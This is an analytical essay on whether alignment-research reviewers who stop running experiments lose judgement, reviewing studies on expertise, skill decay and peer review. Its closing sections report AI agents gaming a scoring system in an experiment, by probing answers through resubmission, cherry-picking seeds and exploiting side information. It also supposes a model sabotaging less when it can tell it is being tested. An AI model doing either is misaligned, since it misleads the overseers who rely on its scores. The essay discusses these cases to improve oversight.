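Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that the company is hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does that work. Clark's remark is evidence that Anthropic expects good judgement to be valuable even in people who no longer run experiments. It is weak evidence of how long that judgement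 lasts, because the new hires have recently been working elsewhere. The Decoder also reports that companies are skipping entry-level hires. Beginners who ran experiments for a senior researcher were learning to do research, and they also told her what had gone wrong.

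## Do people who do the work judge it better than people who only watch?

Collins's tests of interactional expertise centred on Collins himself. Other researchers have compared groups of people who do a kind of work with people who mainly watch it or read about it, in fields from basketball to economics. None of the studies described here tested alignment researchers, so their relevance to automated alignment research depends on how closely their tasks resemble a reviewer's.

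The effect of doing a job is hard to separate from the effect of seeing a lot of it, because people who do a job usually see more of it than anyone else. A fair test needs people who have seen the same amount of the work, only some of whom have done it. It also needs people who used to do the work and stopped, if it is to tell us about reviewers who no longer do research. No study here reports separate results for all of these groups. The researchers also measured different abilities: spotting subtle cues, finding errors, predicting results, and writing reviews that editors or authors value.

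### Spotting subtle cues

*Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) came close to a fair test. It compared ten professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. The players trained for about 7 hours a week. The watchers observed basketball for about 8 hours a week and had an average of 17 years' experience of the sport.

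Everyone saw films of free shots, half of which went in. Each film stopped at one of ten moments between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds after the start, and the viewer pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know". The ball left the shooter's hand after about 0.8 seconds.

| | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Correct, out of the shots they called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
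| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The watchers were no better than the novices by any statistical test. They were about as willing as the players to call a shot early, but were wrong far more often. They may even have been wrong more often than the novices, though that difference fell just short of significance. Reviewers in the same position would be as confident as experts but only as accurate as beginners.

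This result also bears on Bainbridge's point about feedback. People who watch basketball see almost at once whether each shot goes in, thousands of times over. The watchers still didn't learn to predict shots from the shooter's body, so feedback without practice may not be enough for judgements of this sort.

Five of the watchers were coaches who had stopped playing 9.4 years earlier on average, and they are the only people in these studies who clearly resemble lapsed reviewers. Aglioti and colleagues put them in one group with the journalists and describe the whole group as having no direct experience of playing. The group averaged 43.8%. If the coaches had matched the players' 66.7%, the journalists must have scored 21%, about half the novices' score. If the journalists instead did as well as the novices, the coaches scored about 47%. So the coaches were almost certainly much worse than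 the players. But they may never have been as good as professionals, and the watchers were also nine years older than the players on average, so the gap may not come from having stopped.

A second experiment suggests why practice mattered so much. While people watched shots, Aglioti and colleagues sent a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the hand and measured how strongly the muscles responded. Among the players only, a muscle that moves the little finger responded more strongly to misses than to hits at the moment the ball left the shooter's hand. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only measured joint angle that differed between hits and misses. The players seem to have used their own motor system to follow the shot. A reviewer who reads a paper has no comparable movement to follow. Collins and Evans could also reply that their hypothesis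 is about tests that use language alone, and nobody in this experiment had to talk about basketball.

Gymnastics judging is more like reviewing, because a judge assesses a whole performance and has to notice its faults. Here the results conflict. In a video test, 58 judges rated 31 gymnasts on a balance beam skill, and those who could do the skill judged better than those who couldn't. *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (Pizzera, Möller and Plessner, 2018) describes a later test in which 35 judges assessed 21 gymnasts on the vault. Judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one, but being able to perform the skill made no difference.

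The later test had only 35 judges, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Even if half of them could do the skill, the test would have reliably detected only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, large enough that the average judge in one group would outscore roughly five-sixths of the other. No one assigned judges at random to learn the skill, so the better scores in the earlier test may have had other causes, such as a longer career in the sport.

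Pizzera and colleagues also tracked where the judges looked. Judges who could do the vault looked at the gymnasts much as judges with a high licence did, but paid more attention to the feet. Doing the vault seems to have taught these judges something about where to look, which Wentworth considers the hard part, but it didn't improve the scores they gave.

### Finding errors

Researchers can measure detection rates by planting known errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers find. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, describes a medical experiment of this kind that Godlee and colleagues published in 1998. Reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses planted in the paper's design or analysis. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. In later experiments, reviewers missed more than two-thirds of the major errors.

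This is far below the 70% that the invented reviewer from earlier found while she was still doing research. With a detection rate of 25% and all the other assumptions unchanged, the flawed share of the papers she approves is

22.5 ÷ (22.5 + 63) ≈ 26%.

If she found no flaws at all, it would be 32%. A field whose practising reviewers find only a quarter of the flaws can therefore lose little more accuracy when those reviewers stop doing research. This supports Wentworth's side of his argument with Christiano, since it suggests that reviewing is already unreliable before anyone stops practising.

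The medical figures are less worrying for papers with many flaws, because a reviewer needs to find only one serious flaw to reject a paper. If every reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding each of the eight weaknesses, about 10% would have found none (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). In fact 16% found none, so about five in six found at least one. At the same 25% rate, three in four reviewers would miss the flaw in a paper that had only one. If training on approval removes the obvious flaws from agents' work, more of their papers will have only one flaw.

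Porsdam Mann and colleagues give averages that don't separate reviewers who were doing research from those who had stopped. A comparison like that requires records of what each reviewer has done, which software companies keep. Before a programmer's change goes into the shared code, colleagues read and comment on it, and the company's records show which of them have changed or reviewed the same file before.

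In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) analysed about 1.5 million code review comments from five Microsoft projects. They interviewed seven developers about which comments had been useful, classified 844 more by hand, and trained a program to classify the rest. The program relied mainly on whether the code's author later changed the code within a line of the comment. It was wrong about 17% of the time when they checked it against hand-classified comments.

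Reviewers who had changed a file before made a higher proportion of useful comments than those who hadn't. The proportion was 74% compared with 66% in one project, 71% compared with 60% in another, and one to five percentage points higher in the other three. Reviewers who had changed the file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Having reviewed the file before made a much bigger difference. Among people reviewing a file for the first time, 32 to 37% of comments were useful, compared with 65 to 71% among people who had reviewed it before. The proportion rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70 to 80%.

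On these figures, watching seems to matter more than doing. But Bosu and colleagues point out that many Microsoft teams have new developers review code before they may change it, so most people who have changed a file have also reviewed it. An invented example shows how this could produce the whole benefit of having changed a file. Suppose that changing a file teaches a reviewer nothing, and that 35% of comments are useful on a first review and 70% afterwards. Take 100 comments from people who have never changed the file, of which 11 come from first-time reviewers. The number of useful ones is

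11 × 0.35 + 89 × 0.70 ≈ 66.

People who have changed the file have all reviewed it before, so 70% of their comments are useful. The gap is four points, as large as in the Visual Studio project, even though changing the file did not make their comments more useful.

The definition of "useful" also favours people who know the file. Authors didn't find the questions that reviewers asked in order to understand the code useful, and newcomers ask more questions. Most comments weren't about whether the program worked. Many were about spacing, names or documentation, and each of these counted as much as a comment about a serious bug.

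In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) classified 2,500 review comments from an open-source project by hand and scored each useful one by how highly developers rated comments of its type. Of the 15 characteristics of reviewers and code they tested, the strongest predictor of the score was the reviewer's coding experience, measured by the number of files the reviewer had contributed to the project. A tenfold increase in that number went with a score 0.13 points higher, compared with a model baseline of about 3. Reviewers with more coding experience also raised fewer false alarms per real defect they found.

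Unlike at Microsoft, earlier reviews of the same file made no significant difference, and neither did the share of the file the reviewer had written. Reviewers who had been on the project longer wrote slightly less useful comments. Turzo and Bosu found that many people who had joined long ago had contributed very little code. That fits the view that doing the work matters, though these people may not have been watching closely either.

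All 15 characteristics together explained very little of the variation in usefulness (an R² of 0.026). A bigger problem for applying the result to lapsed reviewers is that people who had written a lot of code had also reviewed a lot of it. The two were so closely correlated that Turzo and Bosu could keep only one in their model. They kept coding experience, so the benefit they attribute to writing code could come partly or wholly from reviewing it. The nearest thing in these studies to a measure of lapsing would have been their measure of each reviewer's changes to a file, which gave more weight to recent changes, but they dropped it because it was also too closely correlated with another measure.

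In ordinary software work, people who review code usually write it too. If agents write the code, people will review a lot and write little, and records from before that change include few people who worked that way.

### Predicting results

A reviewer often has to predict what an experiment would show before anyone runs it, for example whether a method that worked on a small model will work on a larger one. Economists have tested whether practice helps with predictions in their own field. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 people online to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. The instructions came in 18 versions that gave different reasons to try hard, such as money or a comparison with other people. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to predict the results of the other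 15.

The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But the usual signs of expertise didn't help to identify the better forecasters. Academics with more citations or experience with the online workforce were no more accurate, and full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors.

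The most telling comparison, by DellaVigna and Pope, is between each academic's forecasts on topics they had worked on and the same academic's forecasts on other topics. Having worked on a topic made no difference to accuracy. Because each person is compared with themselves, this result can't be due to better forecasters choosing certain topics.

DellaVigna and Pope also asked PhD students, undergraduates, business students and 762 online workers to make forecasts. How these groups compare with the academics depends on whether accuracy means making small errors or putting the versions in the right order. If three versions really lead to 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000 key presses, a forecast of 1,300, 1,400 and 1,500 is wrong by 500 each time but has the order right, while a forecast of 1,950, 1,900 and 1,850 is wrong by only 100 on average but has the order backwards. The undergraduates, business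 students and online workers made larger errors than the academics but ordered the versions just as well. The ranking from the online workers' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real one, compared with 0.83 for the academics' average forecasts.

Reviewers of alignment research have to both choose between options and estimate amounts. If an agent proposes five ways to make a model more honest, the reviewer only needs to know which is best. To decide whether the next model is honest enough to release, she needs to estimate how often it will lie. In this experiment, people without training in the field could match experts at choosing but not at estimating.

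Accuracy in one forecast did predict accuracy in others, especially among people who weren't academics. Using measures like this one, DellaVigna and Pope could pick out the best fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academics by 15% on forecasts not used in the selection. The academics had wrongly predicted that highly cited colleagues would do better and that PhD students would do worse. A laboratory that chose reviewers by reputation would be making the same mistake.

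The experiment is a limited guide to reviewing. The task was artificial, the academics spent only a few minutes on their forecasts, and they might have had more of an advantage on a question that depended on detailed knowledge of an industry or institution. The findings may also not carry over from predicting how fast people press keys to predicting machine-learning results. DellaVigna and Pope's measures of expertise, such as rank and citations, reflect past achievement, so they don't distinguish a full professor who runs experiments every week from one who has left them to students for 20 years.

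### Writing a review that senior reviewers like

Only one of these studies involved people judging AI research. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether ICML, a leading machine learning conference, could recruit reviewers who didn't meet its usual requirements. They invited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five top American universities, to review an unpublished paper. Of the 134 who did, the researchers chose the 52 whose reviews the papers' authors and other evaluators liked best. These 52 then reviewed real submissions to ICML 2020 alongside about 3,000 regular reviewers.

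Senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing graded each review from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations), without knowing which group the reviewer belonged to. The novices averaged 2.26 and the regular reviewers 2.08, a gap equivalent to raising 18 in every 100 reviews by one grade. The novices still scored higher when Stelmakh and colleagues compared them only with regular reviewers from the same five universities, who averaged 2.11.

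The novices were new to reviewing for large conferences, but most weren't new to research. Of the 52, 77% had publications and 37% had reviewed before. They had learned to do research but had little practice judging it, whereas reviewers who have stopped doing research have that practice. If the trial supports any position, it is Ryle's, because skill in doing research seems to have carried over to judging it. The trial provides no evidence about whether judgement survives when someone stops doing research.

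The novices also had several advantages. Stelmakh and colleagues had picked them for the quality of their reviews, offered them a senior researcher who would answer questions, and gave them three papers each, while regular reviewers had 5.4 on average. The novices' papers also matched their expertise more closely. Stelmakh and colleagues consider the lighter load part of the method they were testing, but they accept that the better matching could have affected the result. They mention that at NeurIPS 2020, first-time reviewers seemed to write better reviews than people who had reviewed for major conferences before. People may put more effort into their first reviews.

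A more basic problem is that it's unclear what the grades measure. Stelmakh and colleagues didn't define quality for the senior researchers, and they warn that the grades might partly reflect length. The novices' reviews were two-thirds longer than the regular reviewers'. A senior researcher who hasn't noticed a flaw in the paper can't mark a reviewer down for missing it, so a long, polite and detailed review could earn a 3 even if it missed the most important error.

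The trial compared more and less senior people, though Stelmakh and colleagues didn't design it to test practice. ICML's organisers had invited about two-thirds of the regular reviewers, mostly because of their experience or a recommendation. The rest had volunteered and were mostly early in their careers. The invited reviewers averaged 2.11 and the volunteers 2.02. Senior researchers are more likely to have handed their experiments to students, so this is slight evidence that judgement can outlast hands-on work. But Stelmakh and colleagues didn't record who still ran experiments, and the small difference could come from how the organisers chose whom to invite.

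### Which study comes closest

The studies' tasks vary in how closely they resemble judging alignment research, and only some of the studies compared people who did the work with people who didn't.

| Ability measured | Work that people judged | Did doing the work help? | Main difference from judging alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting subtle cues | Basketball shots | Yes, by 23 points over watchers | Answers within seconds, based on body movements |
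| Spotting subtle cues | Gymnastics skills | In one test, but not in the other | Judges see the whole performance |
| Finding errors | Medical papers with planted flaws | No comparison | Researchers knew every planted flaw |
| Finding errors | Changes to software | Yes, but hard to separate from reviewing | Authors decide which comments are useful |
| Predicting results | Experiments on effort | No, for work on the same topic | Forecasts took minutes |
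| Writing a valued review | Machine-learning papers | No comparison, since most were researchers | Nobody checked whether the reviews were right |

The ICML trial is the closest in subject to alignment research, because its reviewers read the same sort of papers that many alignment researchers write. They had to follow an argument, question the experiments and decide whether the results supported the conclusion. But the experiments with planted errors are more relevant to whether a safety assessment is reliable, because that depends on how often reviewers catch errors, not on whether a senior researcher approves.

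Code review resembles another part of checking alignment research, deciding whether an agent's code does what its report claims. But running a program often reveals coding errors, and the studies of code review can't show how well reviewers would do without that feedback.

The basketball experiment found the clearest benefit of practice, but its task was the least like reading a research report. It was most like sensing that the answers in a transcript are odd, though nobody in the study judged text, so it gives little reason to think that this sense comes from running experiments rather than from reading transcripts.

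Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could check technical details such as proofs, while senior researchers assess a paper's importance and other matters that call for broader experience. That might suit a laboratory whose senior staff no longer run experiments, as long as its junior staff still do.

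## How long does judgement last after practice stops?

A researcher who stops doing experiments can lose judgement in two ways. She may forget things and miss mistakes she would once have caught. Her field may also change, and then she misses new kinds of mistake even if she has forgotten nothing. Psychologists have measured forgetting for more than a century, but there is much less evidence on what happens to people whose knowledge goes out of date.

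### Forgetting

Psychologists measure forgetting by training people on a task, testing them, and testing them again after a period without practice. They express the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person scores lower than about 84% of people did straight after training.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results on skill loss after practice stops, from about 8,700 people. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. The paper's summary gives a loss of 1.4 after more than a year without use, but its detailed results show about 1.3, from only three groups totalling 275 people. The loss was larger after breaks of one to seven days (1.01) than after breaks of one to three months (0.65). Waiting longer doesn't bring a skill back,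 so the studies with longer breaks probably used tasks that people forget less easily.

So we can't use the review to work out how much someone loses in a given time. Its comparisons between kinds of task are more useful, though they mix short and long breaks.

| What Arthur and colleagues compared | Larger loss | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Cognitive, 1.15 | Physical, 0.75 |
| Measure of performance | Accuracy, 1.00 | Speed, 0.32 |
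| Kind of test | Recall, 0.96 | Recognition, 0.85 |
| Conditions of the later test | Different from training, 2.07 (four results only) | Same as training, 0.94 |

Reviewing is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most, so the first two rows are bad news for reviewers who stop doing research. If their accuracy falls more than their speed, the number of papers they review won't show the decline.

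A recognition test, such as a multiple-choice question, shows people the right answer among wrong ones, while a recall test requires them to produce it. If judging research is like recognition and doing it is like recall, judgement should last longer than the ability to do research. These results show a difference in that direction, but it is only 0.11 standard deviations. Finding a flaw also takes some recall, because a reviewer has to think of a possible mistake before she can look for it. Confirming a flaw that an AI critic has reported is closer to recognition.

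Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, had far more evidence, 1,344 results from 457 reports, and could estimate the rate of decay. People lost 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy and 0.06 on measures of speed. They lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

Suppose the invented reviewer would have found 20% of flaws without any training, and her years of research raised that to 70%. If research judgement faded as fast as accuracy did in these studies, she would lose half of that 50-point gain in 6.5 months and find only 45% of flaws.

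There are good reasons to expect judgement to decline more slowly than the skills Tatel and Ackerman studied, which involve movement. In the dissertation behind their review, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) left out tests of recognition because someone who recognises a correct performance may be unable to produce one. So people who can no longer produce a correct performance may still recognise one.

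Most participants in such studies also had much less training than a researcher gets. Many of the experiments in the 1998 review ended training as soon as people did the task once without a mistake, and 88% of its results came from laboratories. Arthur and colleagues note that earlier reviewers considered practice beyond that point the best protection against forgetting, but Arthur's team found too few studies that reported it to test this properly. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first-aid assessment two years after certification. Those students had taken a course, whereas an alignment researcher may have done the work daily for ten years.

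Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more forgetting on tasks with greater cognitive demands but only modest losses on complex tasks. Reviewing alignment research is both cognitively demanding and complex, so we can't infer from this whether the loss would be large or small.

Lost skills often return quickly. Tatel reports that in the earliest experiments, people who went back to a skill needed far fewer attempts to reach their old level than they had the first time. He thinks the saying about riding a bicycle describes relearning better than remembering, because an adult who hasn't cycled for years wobbles at first but soon rides smoothly. Wobbling on a bicycle does little harm, but the first chest compressions someone gives after a long break may decide whether a patient survives. Many studies scored several attempts together,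 so quick relearning probably hid some of the loss on the first attempt.

A lapsed reviewer who goes back to running experiments may therefore recover much of her skill faster than she first acquired it, but she risks misjudging research until she does.

### Fourteen years of reviewers' ratings

*That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011) describes a study by Michael Callaham, editor in chief of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and Charles McCulloch. They analysed nearly 15,000 reviews that 1,500 people wrote for the journal between 1994 and 2008, which its editors had rated for quality from 1 to 5. Individual reviewers' scores fell by about 0.04 points a year, and 92% of reviewers got worse. The best reviewers declined too, by 0.03 points a year. The journal's average stayed the same because new reviewers arrived with higher scores than the ones they replaced.

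The decline was very slow. At 0.04 points a year, the average reviewer would take 12.5 years to drop 0.5 points, the difference that earlier research had shown matters to an editor. According to Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010), only 3% of the reviewers who got worse would have done so within five years. *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (Callaham, 2007) says that good reviewers on average stay good for many years and a modest proportion deteriorate. Both statements could be true, since an editor can easily overlook a loss of 0.04 points a year.

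We can't attribute this small decline to lost practice, because the results don't separate reviewers who still did research from those who had stopped. Callaham and McCulloch suggest several causes, including ageing, reaching a verdict too early, outdated knowledge, boredom and competing duties. *Peer Review*, a guide for reviewers, says expectations may also have risen.

Callaham thought motivation was the main cause. In a comment under the Retraction Watch article, he wrote that he still reviewed occasionally but was less willing to explain his concerns in detail, and that many manuscripts were of types he recognised easily. Most reviewers say that with experience their reviews become shorter and focus on methods and larger issues. Shorter reviews may get lower ratings even when their verdicts are right. One reader of Davis's article pointed out that a brilliant senior researcher who correctly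 dismisses a bad paper in one line would score badly.

Several readers who work in laboratories gave another explanation. They said that senior researchers pass much of their reviewing to students and postdocs, often without checking the result. If that happened at this journal, some of the later ratings measure work by students or postdocs.

*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) found that reviewers more than ten years past their hospital training wrote lower-rated reviews than younger ones. Reviewers who had served on editorial boards or reviewed grants wrote higher-rated ones. All of these differences were too weak to be useful for choosing reviewers.

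A laboratory that tracked its own reviewers could see a similar decline and blame it on the move away from experiments. To test that explanation, it would need to spend the same years tracking some colleagues who still run experiments. If their ratings fell as fast, the cause would be something else, such as boredom or a heavier workload.

### Mistakes that did not exist before

Suppose a researcher tested language models until 2023 and then became a full-time reviewer. In her experiments, a program sent the model a list of questions and recorded its answers. The model saw only the questions, so her file names couldn't affect its answers. She had learned to worry about one kind of leak, in which test questions get into the training data.

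By 2026, researchers were also testing agents that open folders, read files and run programs. These agents can work out from file names what a test is for, as Bowkis and colleagues describe.

Suppose a model sabotages its task in 4 of 200 runs when the file name reveals that it is being tested, but would do so in 30 of 200 runs under a neutral name. The report gives a sabotage rate of 2%, when the real rate is 15%. The reviewer checks for leaks as she learned to, finds that none of the test material was in the training data, and approves the report. She hasn't forgotten anything, but when she ran tests herself, it didn't matter whether the model could tell it was being tested.

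A psychologist might have caught this mistake, because psychologists often hide the purpose of an experiment from the people taking part. The reviewer could understand the mistake within a minute if someone described it to her, so outdated knowledge is easier to fix than a lost skill. But she first has to learn that something has changed. Collins found out that his knowledge of underground detectors was out of date only by asking around.

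One commenter on the Retraction Watch article saw the same problem in biology. The commenter thought many senior scientists are out of touch with laboratory techniques and can't spot inconsistent results, while a good postdoc or PhD student may know that the technique described couldn't have produced the data. This is one person's impression, but the failure it describes has little to do with memory.

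Forgetting and outdated knowledge add up. In the earlier invented example, two years out of touch left a reviewer with 12 of the 20 current kinds of mistake and a detection rate of 42%. If she has also forgotten enough to find only 50% of the flaws of the kinds she knows, instead of 70%, her detection rate drops to

0.6 × 50% = 30%.

Practising her old methods might restore her old skill, but that would only raise her from 30% to 42%. If colleagues instead told her about the eight new kinds of mistake, and she became as good at spotting them as she now is at spotting the old ones, she would reach 50%. She needs both to return to 70%. A laboratory that measured only the overall fall from 70% to 30% wouldn't know how much each remedy would help. It could find out by testing her separately on old and new kinds of mistake.

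A reviewer who has stopped doing research might try to keep up by using AI to work with the new methods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports a trial in which Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to do a coding task. On a quiz about the task afterwards, those prompted to use an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The trial covered one basic task and measured learning, so it can't show whether experienced researchers lose judgement or review less well.

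### Does reviewing itself keep judgement alive?

In studies of forgetting, people stop doing a task altogether, but a reviewer still thinks about research every day. If reviewing counts as practice, her judgement could last much longer. Evidence from other fields suggests that whether it does depends on how much of the thinking she does herself.

Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) tested whether watching can replace practice in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*. They trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval warfare, then kept them from playing for eight weeks. During the break, some trainees watched videos of about ten minutes that showed a poor move, explained what was wrong and showed a better one. After the break, these trainees did no better than the rest on a mission they had all practised, but they did better by 0.38 standard deviations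 on a mission that nobody had played.

The result on the new mission is encouraging, because every paper a reviewer reads is new to her. But 22 of the 82 people who watched the videos had chosen to, and these volunteers were more confident in their abilities than those who declined. The videos also identified the poor moves, while a reviewer has to find the mistakes in an AI agent's report herself.

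Airline pilots are a closer match for reviewers, because they moved from flying by hand to supervising a computer that flies. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how this affected their skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots had become worse at some of the mental work of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Other skills stayed relatively intact.

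Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to build, rely on and keep updating a picture of where they are and where they are going, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". His team suggested that how well pilots retain these cognitive skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged.

A reviewer's equivalent of that picture is probably her own sense of what else could explain a result. If she just reads an agent's report and finds it convincing, she is like a pilot who follows the map display. If she works out what could have gone wrong before reading which checks the agent ran, she is still doing the mental work. The pilots' results suggest that only the second approach would preserve her judgement, though nobody in that study reviewed research.

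Even people who keep doing a job can get worse at the part that a machine helps with. Scientific American reports a 2025 study in which Polish endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using an AI detector, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. They were still doing colonoscopies themselves, so the drop may reflect weaker attention more than lost skill. Spotting growths on a live image is also very different from judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

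The journal reviewers in Callaham and McCulloch's study also kept practising, in that they went on reviewing, but the ratings their editors gave them still slipped. At Microsoft, by contrast, people's comments became more useful over their first few reviews of the same file. Those reviewers could see whether the author changed the code in response.

### What a reviewer finds out about her mistakes

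Callaham and McCulloch recommended that reviewers work deliberately on their weaknesses, which requires immediate feedback, but added that this would be almost impossible because reviewers typically get none. Their journal shares every review of a paper with all of its reviewers, along with the editor's decision letter. Callaham still couldn't think of a way to give reviewers the detailed feedback they wanted. Retraction Watch also mentions a 2002 study he co-wrote that found simple written feedback to reviewers ineffective.

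Other people's reviews show a reviewer where colleagues disagree with her, but not who was right. If everyone missed the same flaw, their agreement will make her more confident. Editors' ratings have the same limit, because editors give them when they decide on the paper, usually long before anyone could know whether its result holds up.

When an experiment fails, the researcher knows something is wrong because she got a result she didn't expect, even if she doesn't yet know what. She can then change one thing at a time and rerun it until she finds the cause, which teaches her how that mistake shows up in results.

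She also gets this lesson far more often. If a researcher runs four experiments a week for 45 weeks and a quarter fail, she has 45 failures a year to explain. The lapsed reviewer from the earlier example reads 100 papers a year and approves 18 flawed ones. If one in ten of those flaws comes to light within the year, she hears about two of her mistakes, and the other 16 look to her like correct verdicts.

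Experiments don't give feedback on every mistake, though. A researcher will look for a bug that ruins her result, but she may never notice one that makes her method look better. In the earlier honesty training example, the shared templates caused no crashes and produced the result the agent had hoped for, so a researcher who made the same mistake would have had no reason to look for it.

Mistakes that make a method look good are the most likely to reach a reviewer, because agents, like people, tend to fix whatever makes their results look bad. Years of debugging failed runs may therefore be less useful for catching these mistakes than one would expect from the number of failures. Researchers usually discover them when someone repeats the experiment or tries the method elsewhere. For example, Anthropic tested its agents' best method in production training and found no significant improvement.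 Reviewers could learn from these events too, if someone tells them which of the papers they approved turned out to be wrong.

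## How much alignment research can be checked without a researcher's judgement?

A reviewer needs no special judgement to catch a mistake that a test reveals. When Anthropic tried one of its agents' methods in production training, anyone could have seen from the scores that the gain had disappeared. If most alignment research came with such tests, it would matter much less that reviewers were out of practice. How far tests can replace judgement depends on the kind of research and on who designed the test.

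### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether some quantity improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In normal science, which includes most biology and physics, evaluators also ask whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it and what it predicts. Conceptual research is work that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle when someone has to judge it, so people can only think and argue about it. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

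Some alignment research is number-go-up work, such as lowering the rate at which a model flatters its users. Some is normal science, such as an experiment showing that a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways. Deciding whether the next model is safe is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

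A reviewer of number-go-up work has to read a score and know what it measures. Reviewing normal science takes more than that, but Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it because scientists have made clear progress and largely agree on what they have learned. He credits this to experiments and mathematics, which keep correcting people's ideas. But that record comes mostly from scientists judging work similar to their own. It is encouraging for reviewers who have stopped doing research only if the corrections came mostly from the experiments rather than from the experience of the people reading about them.

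Carlsmith thinks people are much worse at judging conceptual research than empirical research, and points to the long-lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics. A reviewer who stops running experiments may not get any worse at judging conceptual work, because people judge it the same way they produce it, by thinking and arguing, and she can keep practising both. But her knowledge of the experiments that the arguments depend on will go out of date.

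### Who decides what to measure

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) sorts the field by purpose. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have settled the aim. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

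He counts designing benchmarks (standard tests with a score) as conceptual work. Researchers usually design them alongside their experiments, and he says this is often the hardest part of the research. But he thinks agents could soon automate the rest of empirical research, because it takes much the same skills as research on making models more capable. Choosing measures is harder to automate, because there are few ways to tell whether a new measure is an improvement. He therefore expects a period when automated experiments are plentiful and better measures are especially valuable.

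*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a post by frmsaul on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. It argues that tasks where the goal is to raise a number suit AI agents because anyone can measure how well an agent did. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

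The expertise is needed when choosing the score, as it is when writing the answer keys and test cases that Wei describes. Reviewers of direct alignment work also need to know what else a fix might break. For instance, training that makes a model more consistent can reinforce bad tendencies it already has.

### Cheating that a score doesn't reveal

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, nine agents learned to train a strong model with a weak teacher and scored 0.97, compared with the human researchers' 0.23. People had chosen the problem, the scoring method and the data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how hard they tried to prevent cheating. For example, they made sure that models couldn't solve the task by remembering their training data, and they balanced the coding questions so that difficulty gave no clue to the answer.

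The agents cheated anyway. Besides the agent that always picked the most common answer in mathematics, some ran the code they were supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Others worked out which AI model had written each piece of code, because some models were right more often than others. Some trained a method many times with different random seeds, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one.

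In the cleverest trick, the agents used the scoring system to find correct answers. They changed their answer to one test question, left all the others alone and resubmitted. If the score went up, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

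None of the researchers had predicted any of these hacks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Testing the methods on harder questions from the same subject didn't always expose the hacks, because some tricks in mathematics and coding worked on those questions too. A high score alone doesn't show whether an agent earned it, and Anthropic concludes that people need to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. Carlsmith calls inspecting the methods "process-focused" evaluation and judging the finished work "output-focused" evaluation.

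Most of these tricks are easy to recognise in a plain description of the method, so a reviewer who no longer does research could probably have caught them too by reading the methods. She would have missed them if she had looked only at the scores. Unless she knew how hard the problem was, she would also be less likely than a practising researcher to suspect a score of 0.97 when most earlier methods reached about 0.2.

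### Why a method stops working

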